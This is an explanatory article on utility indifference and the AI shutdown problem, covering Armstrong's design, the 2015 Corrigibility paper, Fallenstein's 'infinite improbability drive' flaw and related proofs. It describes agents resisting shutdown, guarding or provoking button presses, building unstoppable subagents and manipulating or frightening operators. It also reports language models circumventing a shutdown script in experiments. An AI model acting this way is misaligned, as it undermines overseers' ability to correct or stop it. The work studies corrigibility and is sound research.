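# Utility indifference and the infinite improbability drive

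## The shutdown button and the idea of indifference

Utility indifference is a method for designing an artificial agent that neither seeks nor avoids a shutdown or a change of goals. The designers adjust how the agent scores outcomes so that it expects the same score whether or not the shutdown happens, which leaves it nothing to gain by interfering. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. An AI that cared about the explosion would have to seize the detonator before misbehaving. An indifferent AI would probably skip that step, because the plan is simpler without it. Armstrong made the AI indifferent by tying the detonation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement.

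A few years later, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) put a variation of the technique into a small formal model and checked it against a list of requirements. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Armstrong was their co-author. The paper takes its date from a January 2015 workshop, but MIRI announced it in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and Fallenstein wrote a post about it before the end of that year. The post explains a flaw in the version the paper analysed. The agent acts as if nobody will ever press its button, so it calculates that it gains by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever it is unlucky. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

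### Why an agent would guard its off switch

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent values an even chance of a utility of 100 or 0 as much as a certain utility of 50.

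An agent that follows that rule resists shutdown because of its goal, even though the rule doesn't mention survival. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a wiki article on the method, gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. It will make fewer if someone switches it off, so any option that makes this less likely scores well. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it has the same reason to delete a shutdown routine that its programmers added. It also has reason to resist a change of goals, because an agent that maximises one function gives a low score to a future in which it maximises another, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it the other one.

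Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how far this argument reaches. He argues that an agent may have many goals, and that if respect for human wishes is among them, staying on may not serve its goals as a whole. He adds that the agent should treat a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on will end badly. Both points seem sound for an agent whose goals are roughly right. But the button is meant for agents whose goals are wrong, so Soares and colleagues treat the agent's normal utility function as a first, untrusted attempt to specify what the programmers want.

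Experiments on language models don't settle the matter. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut that to 2% in o3, to zero in GPT-5 and only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of what Schlatter's group saw may therefore have been confusion about instructions rather than the incentive of a maximiser.

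The shutdown problem is how to build useful agents that do not resist shutdown. Researchers are still working on it, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn recordings of agents at work into tests of how they respond to a shutdown request. Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then makes one observation, which includes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button (s = 1) or have not (s = 0). Then it takes a second and final action, a2. The agent has a probability for each observation that could follow each first action, so it can foresee that some first actions, such as lying to the programmers, make a press less likely.

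The programmers supply two utility functions. One, u, scores normal work. The other, v, scores behaviour after a press, and in this problem it rewards shutting down. (The 2015 paper writes them UN and US.) The task is to combine the two into a single function U, such that an agent maximising U meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
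3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents (programs or machines that work for it) and successors only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises u.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They study the shutdown button as a simplified version of that problem, and say they do not expect anyone to put such a button on a real machine.

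They rejected the idea of penalising interference with the button, because an agent that gains by avoiding shutdown, and loses points for a list of forbidden methods, has a reason to search for a method that is not on the list. They compared this to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They looked instead for a utility function U under which the agent gains nothing by interfering.

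### A fixed reward fails in both directions

The simplest combination uses u if nobody presses the button and v if someone does, with v giving a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for anything else. Suppose a factory agent's output scores 100 on u if nobody interrupts it, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could give up 10 units of output to guard the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or to provoke a press, which raises the chance to 90%. Its expected scores are as follows.

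| First action | u if no press | Chance of a press | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 100 | Score if c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 100 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Guard the button | 90 | 10% | 81 | 91 | 101 |
| Provoke a press | 90 | 90% | 9 | 99 | 189 |

With no reward for shutting down, the agent guards the button, because guarding it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 = 81 and leaving it alone has 0.5 × 100 = 50. With a reward of 200, it provokes a press. Soares and colleagues proved that thresholds of this kind exist whenever an agent can give up some u to shift the chance of a press. In this example, the agent guards the button when the reward is below 77.5 and provokes a press when it is above 102.5. Provoking a press is the more alarming failure, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm until the programmers press it.

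A reward of 100 works in the table, but it is fragile. If interference lowers the score by 1 unit instead of 10, the safe range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. The range also shifts with the value of uninterrupted work, so no constant chosen in advance can stay within it whatever the agent learns about its prospects. If a large order doubles that value to 200 and c stays at 100, normal work scores 150 and guarding the button scores 181. If orders collapse and the work is worth only 40, normal work scores 70 and provoking a press scores 93.

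Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a grid version of the problem, in which an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If the agent is penalised for refusing the request, it detours to a button that disables the tile, and if it is rewarded for accepting, it loops back to trigger the request. When Hudson trained agents on this kind of grid, both small and large rewards for accepting updates produced the intended behaviour rarely at best. In a second, fruit-picking task, however, large rewards did nearly as well as his own method.

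Elliott Thornley generalized this pattern in a 2024 theorem. In Thorstad's account, an agent whose preferences meet six conditions will reliably prevent the button press if it prefers what happens without one, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what happens after one. One of the conditions is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

### The compensating term

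Adding a constant to a utility function does not change which action comes out on top. It does change how that function compares with another one, and this gives the designer some freedom: v can keep its ranking of ways to behave after a press while its overall level slides up or down to match u. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, presented an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate the choice of its future values, and Soares and colleagues adapted the technique to the three-step model. Their U equals u if s = 0, and v + f(a1) if s = 1, where

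f(a1) = E[u | not pressed; a1] − E[v | pressed; a1].

The first expression on the right is the average u the agent expects if it takes a1 and the button is not pressed. The second is the average v it expects if it takes a1 and the button is pressed. So the agent's compensation after a press is the u it would have expected without one, minus the v it expected with one.

The definition isn't circular, even though the expected v depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. When the agent picks its second action, a1 is in the past and f(a1) is a fixed number, so after a press the agent does whatever maximises v. We can work out that action first and then use it to compute f.

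Take the factory again, and let v be 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on.

- **Work normally.** The term is 100 − 1 = 99. After a press, shutting down scores 1 + 99 = 100 and carrying on scores 99, so the agent shuts down. Without a press it scores 100. The expected score is 100.
- **Guard the button.** The term is 90 − 1 = 89, and the score is 90 with a press or without.
- **Provoke a press.** The score is again 90 either way.

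Normal work wins by 10, exactly the amount of u lost by interfering, and the probability of a press no longer affects the comparison. The same happens if the work becomes worth 200 (200 against 190) or 40 (40 against 30), because the compensation changes with the agent's prospects. In general, both branches of U have the expected value E[u | not pressed; a1], so their weighted average is the same whatever the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues conclude from this that the agent obeys a press and will not give up any u, however little, to change the chance of one. The algebra also means that the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button.

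### Subagents that nobody can stop

The requirement about subagents and successors fails outright. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines come to a safe halt when someone presses the button. Suppose this takes a little extra effort and lowers the expected u from 100 to 99.9, and that v is 1 if everything halts and minus a million if the agent shuts itself down while the machines drive on.

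With stoppable machines, the agent expects a score of 99.9 whether or not the button is pressed. With unstoppable machines, the compensation f is 100 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,100, so the score after a press is −1,000,000 + 1,000,100 = 100. The agent therefore skips the extra effort, because the compensation has grown by exactly the size of the disaster. In general, by their Theorem 6, the agent takes whichever action is better on u, even if it is only slightly better on u and far worse on v after a press.

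Arbital traces the trouble to the minus sign in front of v and draws a rule from it: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The article attributes the mistake to Armstrong's original report. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, wrote that his version avoids this failure but still leads an agent to take bad gambles. They saw no easy way to fix the formula above, because the compensation that hides the damage also produces the indifference. An agent that behaves exactly like a u-maximiser until the button is pressed has no reason to devote resources to what happens afterwards. Requiring stoppable successors above all else would not work either, because the agent could pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

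Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, likewise lists inheritance by successors among the things indifference fails to ensure. He also proved that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. These environments include an action that lets the agent overwrite its own reward with a high constant, so the proof is at least as relevant to reward tampering as to the button.

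### How much obedience indifference secures

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties. It is obedient, meaning that it and its subagents would shut down whenever a request arrived. It ensures vigilance, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue looks worse than stopping it. It is cautious, meaning that stopping it does no harm on average.

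They proved that utility indifference secures only a weak form of this. The agent obeys in circumstances where this particular human would in fact ask. The proof doesn't cover a press in circumstances where this human would never have pressed the button, such as one by a colleague with different worries.

Even the weak form depends on four conditions. First, the human must remain vigilant when the agent maximises u on the assumption that the button won't be pressed. Second, obedience must still be possible after anything the agent does on that assumption. Third, both a request and the absence of one must have some chance of occurring, whatever the agent does. Fourth, stopping must never be harmful on average. These are large concessions, because the second condition rules out the unstoppable machinery and the first rules out most of what people fear from a manipulative agent.

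Carey and Everitt give a case where vigilance fails because an AI can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request shutdown. Without manipulation, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they prefer it, which is half the time. After manipulation, they may not ask. The indifferent agent manipulates the operator because doing so raises its score when no request comes, and it obeys any request it does receive. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, below the zero that Carey and Everitt set as the minimum for a beneficial agent.

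## How an indifferent agent comes to bet on unlikely events

The factory agent left its button alone because interfering lowered the average u it could expect in the cases where nobody pressed the button. When it chooses its first action, it tries only to raise that average. But an agent can raise the average without improving any outcome, by arranging for somebody to press the button in the bad cases so that they no longer count toward it.

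### Why only the unpressed cases count

Write p(s = 0; a1) for the chance that nobody presses the button after the agent takes a1, and p(s = 1; a1) for the chance that somebody does. The expected value of U is the average over the two cases, weighted by those chances:

E[U; a1] = p(s = 0; a1) × E[U | s = 0; a1] + p(s = 1; a1) × E[U | s = 1; a1].

Without a press, U is just u. So

E[U | s = 0; a1] = E[u | s = 0; a1].

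After a press, U is v plus the compensating term f(a1), a fixed number by then, so we can add it to the average of v:

E[U | s = 1; a1] = E[v | s = 1; a1] + f(a1)

= E[v | s = 1; a1] + E[u | s = 0; a1] − E[v | s = 1; a1]

= E[u | s = 0; a1].

The two v terms cancel. Both cases now have the same average, and their probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

E[U; a1] = E[u | s = 0; a1].

The agent therefore takes whichever first action has the highest expected u given no press. To calculate this expectation, we drop every outcome that includes a press and divide the probabilities of the rest by the chance of no press, which makes them add up to 1. Because we divide by this chance, it must be above zero, but it can be as small as we like.

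The calculation no longer depends on the overall probability of a press, which is why indifference looked like a success. It still depends on which outcomes coincide with a press, and an agent can often influence that.

### A coin and a mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Under u, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the coin land, or first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin comes up tails.

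If the agent only watches, the button's state carries no information about the coin, and the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Heads is then certain given no press, and the score is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

We can check this against the compensating term, again letting v be 1 for shutting down. With the arm in place, the term is 10 − 1 = 9. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and it scores 1 + 9 = 10, the same as it would have scored on heads. An agent that only watched would have scored 0 on the same toss if nobody pressed the button.

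Two more devices help isolate the cause. One presses the button at random half the time, regardless of how the coin lands, and the other presses it on heads.

| Device | Chance of a press | Chance of heads if no press | Score on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any, if unrelated to the coin | 50% | 5 |
| Presses at random | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Presses on tails | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Presses on heads | 50% | 0% | 0 |

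All three devices make a press equally likely, but their scores range from 0 to 10. Although the agent is indifferent to how often somebody presses its button, it cares a great deal whether the presses coincide with bad luck.

Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any u to change the chance of a press, yet it would spend 3 units on the arm. The two are consistent because the theorem is about expected u given no press, which the arm raises from 5 to 10 − 3 = 7. The button is therefore less protected than the theorem seems to imply. The agent would build the arm, which violates the requirement that it not cause a press. It would also want to remove an existing device that presses on heads, which violates the requirement that it not prevent one.

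### The lottery ticket

Fallenstein's example was a lottery ticket, bought together with a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Suppose the ticket costs 1, pays 100 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. On its own it is worth 100/1,000,000 − 1 = −0.9999, so the agent doesn't buy it. With the device attached, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so buying it scores 100 − 1 = 99.

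The odds no longer affect the score, which would still be 99 if the chance of winning were one in a billion. The agent would pay any price below 100 for a ticket with a fair price of 0.0001, and if it could choose among lotteries, it would take the one with the biggest prize.

The agent needs no false belief to bet this way. It predicts a one-in-a-million chance of winning and a 999,999-in-a-million chance of being shut down. But it also expects a compensating term of 99 − 1 = 98 after a loss, which together with the 1 for shutting down brings its score to 99. It therefore makes the same choice as a gambler who is certain of winning. Testing the agent's predictions would not reveal this flaw, because the predictions are accurate.

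*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a retelling of the 2015 paper, helps explain this with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one, so the player should put all $100 in the red box. The player acts as if red were guaranteed, while knowing that the toss may give them the blue box.

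Unlike the real money that the casino attendant hands over, the agent's 98 is only a number in its utility function, and nobody receives it. The agent's owners have paid for a losing ticket, and their machine has switched itself off.

The infinite improbability drive in Adams's novel takes a spaceship through every point in the universe at once, causing absurd coincidences as a side effect. In one, the ship picks up two characters who have just been thrown into space. Yudkowsky's joke fits the agent's choices because the agent acts as if it could make any event happen, however unlikely, by ensuring that the button is pressed if the event does not occur. But unlike Adams's drive, which causes the coincidences, the agent's device has no effect on the lottery.

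Other ways of combining u and v can fail similarly. Arbital describes a scheme that gives u a weight of 75% and v a weight of 25%, whatever the real chance that the button is pressed. An agent built on that scheme would act as if buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket lost gave it a 75% chance of winning. This drive is weaker than the one in the 2015 paper, but 75% is still far above a lottery ticket's real odds.

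The agent doesn't need a lottery, because any uncertainty about how well its work will go can serve the same purpose. Suppose the factory agent's normal work scores 100 on average, but one run in a thousand goes perfectly and scores 300. For 10 units, the agent could build a device that triggers a press in every run except the perfect ones. The device would raise its score from 100 to 290 but leave the factory idle in 999 runs out of 1,000. Soares and colleagues warn of this kind of agent, which gambles wildly and has itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

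### Frightening the operators after a setback

An agent that cannot physically reach its shutdown button needs a person to press it, and people press shutdown buttons when they are alarmed. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent may commit in advance to destructive acts whenever things go less well than they could have.

Suppose the factory agent is waiting to hear about a contract. Winning it is worth 150 on u and losing it is worth 50, with even chances, so the agent expects 100. It could program a forklift to ram the shelves if the factory loses the contract. If that always makes the programmers press the button, the button goes unpressed only if the factory wins, so the agent's score rises to 150.

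The broken shelves don't lower the agent's score. The u it loses in the pressed cases doesn't count, and if v penalises the damage, the compensating term grows by the same amount, as it did with the unstoppable construction machinery. The agent therefore has no reason to choose a mild alarm over a violent one, but it does prefer a reliable one, because it scores the full 150 only if the programmers always respond. If they responded only 80% of the time, some lost contracts would remain among the unpressed cases, and the score would be about 133 before subtracting the damage in those cases.

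Good news creates the opposite incentive. Programmers who distrust u might well press the button when the agent achieves something that u scores very highly, such as control over a great deal of money or equipment. Like the device that presses the button when the coin lands heads, this habit removes the agent's best outcomes from the average. Soares and colleagues note that the agent would then have an incentive to change the programmers to rid them of the habit. I find this case more worrying, because the programmers most need a working button when a utility function they distrust gives a very high score.

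Yudkowsky and Soares restate the problem in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their dialogue, a computer scientist keeps proposing fixes for the shutdown problem. One fix, which they leave unspecified, is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. This gives the AI an incentive to "terrify the user whenever it gets a setback", because it believes that any setback certain to lead to a press cannot happen. They don't name utility indifference, but their description matches what Soares and colleagues had proved about it. Raemon (2025), who worked on the book's website and reproduced the passage in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, recalls that an earlier draft attributed Yudkowsky and Soares's strong confidence that the problem is hard to the technical intuitions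 they gained from this research.

A fixed reward for shutting down also makes pressing the button attractive after a setback, as it did when the factory's orders collapsed, but the timing is different. The *Pedagogical Guide* gives the example of a covered coin. A blue box holds $100 if the coin landed heads and nothing if tails. The player gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, in which case they get a red box holding $50. Before the attendant uncovers the coin, the player has no reason to prefer either box. If the coin turns out to be tails, the player presses the button.

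That player reacts to news that has already arrived. In the three-step model, the agent has to act before the news arrives, because the compensation depends on its first action. The agent also gains more from the trick than the player does. With a fixed $50 in the red box, a plan to press on tails is worth $75 on average. If the attendant instead recalculated the amount in the red box to match what the blue box holds when nobody presses, the same plan would be worth $100.

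### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that this theory judges an action by how strongly it indicates good outcomes, while causal decision theory judges it by how much it helps cause them. The two usually agree, but they can disagree when an action is a sign of something the agent cannot change. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that the evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it favours actions that would be good news over actions that do some good.

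*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 10 November 2014) describes a case that Fallenstein and Soares devised, in which an evidential agent pays a large sum for good news.

 The agent invests in the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, known to be honest and extremely good at predicting what AI systems will do, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on request, and sends an email asking for the money in only two situations:

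- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay; or
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The email explains all this without revealing which situation holds. An evidential agent that receives it pays, reasoning that paying would indicate no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would indicate a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The payment doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, because that is already settled.

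Paying is a far worse policy than refusing. If the predictions are always right, an agent that pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the other 0.4%, or $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. In a comment on the post, Abram Demski pointed out that an evidential agent that knew about the scheme beforehand would send the researcher's emails to its spam folder. Fallenstein agreed, and took this as a sign that such agents are not stable if they can modify themselves.

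Isaacs and Levinstein think a case of this type, known as XOR Blackmail, supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer one that needs no uncanny predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure any later light is red too. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will always make the same choice. If he is someone who pays, a red light may come from his own tampering, so it is weaker evidence of torture. The evidential theory therefore tells him to pay, though the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning fails on one disputed view of how people should treat evidence about their own place in time.

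John pays a dollar to rig the light so that red is less alarming, much as the indifferent agent builds the mechanical arm so that an unpressed button is a sign of good luck. But John's preferences are ordinary. His mistake comes from his decision rule, and he would keep his dollar if he switched to causal decision theory. The indifferent agent's conditioning is in the compensating term of its utility function. Fallenstein's model of indifference already assumes that the agent works out probabilities from what its actions cause, and the agent still builds the arm because doing so does cause a higher value of U.

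Suppose the investor follows causal decision theory, but has a shutdown button and maximises U. It refuses to pay the researcher, because paying would not affect the scandal. Yet before any email arrives, it would pay up to $0.6 million for a device that presses its button if the scandal breaks, because removing a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million raises its average outcome without a press by that amount. Unlike the evidential investor, which wished to avoid the email, it would not wish to avoid the offer. A better decision rule therefore isn't enough, and the designers have to change how they calculate U. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might work for this where conditional reasoning fails.

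## Armstrong's chance event and the bad bets that remain

Armstrong told Fallenstein that the 2015 paper's version of indifference differed in an important way from his own. Armstrong's original has a chance event between the button and its effect, so the agent compares different futures when it calculates its compensation.

### Worlds with the same history

In Armstrong's 2010 design, pressing the button starts a chance event x, such as a quantum measurement, and the explosives go off only if x = 1. The designers make that outcome very likely but not certain.

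Take any history of the world up to the moment of the measurement. Two sets of futures can follow it, one in which the detonator works (x = 1) and one in which it fails (x = 0). Futures in which it fails keep their ordinary u, and so do futures in which nobody starts the measurement. A future in which it works scores

u − (average u if x = 1) + (average u if x = 0),

where both averages cover only futures that share that history. Armstrong proved that, up to the moment of the measurement, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability that x = 1.

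Armstrong added the restriction to a shared history after his first attempt failed. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on the same idea, he recalls that he first averaged over all futures, until the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could break the indifference. One example in the comments is an AI that doesn't know whether a backup of its code exists. Being blown up without a backup is worth 0, and the other three combinations are each worth 2. If all four are equally likely, explosions average 1 and failures average 2, so the correction adds 1 to every explosion. The AI is then indifferent until it learns that it has no backup. After that, an explosion is worth 1 and a failure 2, so it has a reason to interfere. Comparing only futures that share a history prevents this, because the cases with and without a backup get separate corrections.

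Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss because its probability stays constant and the AI can never work out the result beforehand. If the AI could become certain that the detonator would work, the average for x = 0 would cover only impossible worlds, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

Readers of the post doubted that the correction was practical. One argued that designers can filter a utility function only if they know it, in which case they don't need to. The reply was that the correction requires designers to know the function, but not to foresee which outcomes it will favour. Another reader argued that an AI which ignores one set of explosives would still take into account everything else an alarmed observer might do, such as calling the power plant, and so would keep appearing cooperative. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference,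 though the AI might spend time neutralising the other countermeasures first.

### The lottery objection of 2010

Four years before Fallenstein's post, a commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* described the lottery trick. The commenter imagined being indifferent to dying and considered a lottery with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of winning 99. Its expected value is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as not playing. But suppose the commenter plays and commits to suicide after a loss. The commenter then survives only after a win, so if death is worth as much as the average future with survival, the plan is worth 99.

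The commenter made the objection more precise by adding a hired agent. The agent enters a lottery draw at 11 p.m., tries to kill the commenter if the ticket loses, and wires the winnings at 1 a.m. if the ticket wins. The commenter avoids all news until midnight, so that no observation distinguishes the winning histories from the losing ones.

Armstrong answered that his formal version makes the agent indifferent to the result of one particular quantum event, not to dying in general. The hired agent can only activate the detonator. By then the ticket has already lost, and whether the detonator works doesn't change that. The compensation for an explosion is therefore the average after a loss, which is −1, and the whole plan is worth 0 again. If the ticket wins, nobody starts the measurement, so the win is not part of the comparison.

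The commenter agreed, and said the confusion came partly from a definition that grouped worlds by what the AI can observe. But the objection does hold against the formula in the 2015 paper, which compensates the agent for a press with the average over futures in which nobody presses.

### What the agent acts on when the signal can fail

Fallenstein put the chance event into the three-step model. The agent now observes x as well as s, and x is 1 if the signal gets through. It switches to v only if both are 1. Its utility function U equals u if s = 0 or x = 0, and otherwise equals

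v − E[v | s = x = 1; a1] + E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a1].

Only the last term differs from the 2015 formula. It averages u over the cases where someone presses the button and the signal fails.

If nobody presses, U is u. If somebody presses and the signal fails, U is again u, with an average of E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a1]. If the signal gets through, the two v terms cancel on average and leave that same expression. Altogether,

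E[U; a1] = p(s = 0; a1) × E[u | s = 0; a1] + p(s = 1; a1) × E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a1].

The agent therefore chooses its first action as if the probability of any event A were

q(A; a1) = p(s = 0; a1) × p(A | s = 0; a1) + p(s = 1; a1) × p(A | s = 1, x = 0; a1).

Fallenstein describes q as setting the probability of a press that works to zero and scaling up the probability of a press that fails, so that the overall chance of a press stays the same.

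Now suppose that x is independent of everything else, including the agent's action. Take an event A that doesn't involve x, such as a ticket winning. Once somebody has pressed the button, the failure of the signal is no evidence about A, so p(A | s = 1, x = 0; a1) = p(A | s = 1; a1). Putting this into q gives

q(A; a1) = p(s = 0; a1) × p(A | s = 0; a1) + p(s = 1; a1) × p(A | s = 1; a1) = p(A; a1).

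The agent acts on the true odds of every event that doesn't involve x. Fallenstein could not see how to build an improbability drive under this assumption, but left open whether anyone could prove it impossible. In the toy model, the proof follows from the definitions, because a drive has to change the odds of something like a lottery and q leaves those odds unchanged. The ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 with a one-in-a-million chance is now worth −0.9999 with or without the device that presses the button after a loss. Outside the toy model, a failed signal may have its own consequences, which Armstrong later worried about.

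The drive returns if the agent can influence x. The agent makes sure that somebody presses the button, then arranges for the signal to get through unless the ticket wins. The signal now fails only if the ticket wins, so under q the ticket is certain to win and scores 99.

Very little influence over the signal is enough to make a win far more likely than a loss when the signal fails. Suppose the signal fails naturally once in 10^100 presses, and the agent can build a saboteur that acts only after a win and cuts the signal one time in a million. A win followed by a cut has a probability of 10^−12, and a loss followed by a natural failure has a probability of about 10^−100. If the signal fails for either reason, a win is therefore about 10^88 times as likely as a loss. The more reliable the designers make the button, the less tampering the agent needs. This is a strong reason to define x as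 the result of a quantum measurement, which the agent can't alter, rather than as the arrival of a signal on a wire, which it might be able to alter.

### The bet with the businessperson

Even when the agent can't affect x, q is badly wrong about x itself. In Fallenstein's example, the signal gets through with probability 1 − 10^−100, but after a button press the agent acts as if the signal were certain to fail.

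A clever agent could notice that the people around it use different odds from its own, and Fallenstein imagines it offering a businessperson a bet. The agent will ensure that somebody presses its button. If the signal gets through, the agent will give the businessperson everything it owns, and if the signal fails, the businessperson will give the agent everything they own, which is ten times as much. The businessperson sees a one-in-10^100 risk of losing and accepts.

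If the agent's assets are worth 100 on u, the deal's real expected result is a loss of almost exactly 100, but the agent scores it as a gain of 1,000. It would also accept far worse terms, since it gives no weight to what it gives up when the signal gets through. Armstrong had described this property during the 2010 exchange, apparently without seeing it as a danger. He wrote in the comments on his post that rewards promised for x = 0 count in full even if x = 1, while "rewards promised for X=1 do not show up anywhere in your utility".

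The deal also gives the agent a motive to have its button pressed. Without a press, q assigns x its true odds and the bet looks terrible. A press makes it attractive, so the agent violates the requirement that it have no incentive to cause one. Keeping x secret wouldn't prevent such bets, because anyone who sees whether the agent switches after a press can tell what x was.

Fallenstein also noticed that the averages given s = 1 are undefined for any action that makes a press impossible. The post ends with a variant meant to fix this, which depends on whether s and x are equal, but its formula appears to have the two cases swapped. As printed, the agent keeps u when s = x = 1, which is when it should switch to v. With the cases exchanged, the agent follows u when s ≠ x, and when s = x it follows v with a correction that makes the averages match. The score is then E[u | s ≠ x; a1].

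Fallenstein wrote that the variant still leads the agent to take the businessperson's bet, and the corrected formula agrees. But it also makes the lottery device work again. With the device attached, s ≠ x can happen in two ways:

- the ticket wins, nobody presses and x = 1, with a probability of about 10^−6; or
- the ticket loses, the device presses and x = 0, with a probability of about 10^−100.

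The agent therefore acts as if the ticket were almost certain to win. Because x is almost always 1, assuming s ≠ x is nearly the same as assuming that nobody presses, which was the mistake in the 2015 formula. Armstrong's original does not need this variant because it corrects only histories that reach the measurement, where both results are possible.

### Why some bad bets are unavoidable

A better formula can't remove every bad bet and keep the agent fully indifferent. Audere, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proved this in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*. The proof concerns an event, such as a press, and two conditions on the agent's choice between any actions A and B:

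- **Weak indifference.** If A has a higher expected u than B given that the event happens, and also a higher expected u given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
- **Sane pure bets.** If A and B make the event equally probable, and A has a higher expected u, the agent prefers A.

An agent that broke weak indifference would accept less u in both cases to make one of them more likely. An agent that broke the condition on pure bets would turn down u even when its choice did not affect the event's probability.

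In Audere's counterexample, either Northland or Southland will win a war. The agent should be indifferent to which country wins, but it can profit by sending a courier to carry a bet to one of them. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who will probably persuade whichever king he visits to surrender, so that country's chance of winning falls to 10%. He charges a fee of 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

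| Courier visits | Bet on | u if Northland wins | u if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The circle starts with the courier in Northland carrying a bet on Northland. Switching the bet to Southland doesn't change the odds of the war and raises expected u from 0.1 to 0.8, so under sane pure bets the agent must prefer the switch. Sending that bet to Southland saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. Under sane pure bets the agent must then prefer switching the bet to Northland, and under weak indifference it must prefer taking that bet to Northland to save the fee. The agent is back where it started, having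 preferred each step to the one before. A similar circle can be built for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

The 2015 agent satisfies weak indifference, so it must fail on pure bets. In Audere's example, an agent that wants paperclips bets on whether somebody will press its button, and a sealed container hides the bet until long after the decision. The agent accepts a bet that creates one extra paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. Fallenstein's agent fails the same condition. Once it has decided to have its button pressed, it prefers to make the bet on x, even though the bet lowers its expected u and doesn't affect whether it switches.

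A defender of indifference could reject the condition on pure bets, and a commenter on the proof gives a good reason to. Suppose an AI is meant to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies in cooperation with people, or release a virus that makes people smarter and makes them love the AI too much to ever shut it down. Both plans carry almost no risk of anyone pressing the shutdown button. If the risks are exactly equal, the condition requires the AI to choose the plan with the higher u, which is the virus.

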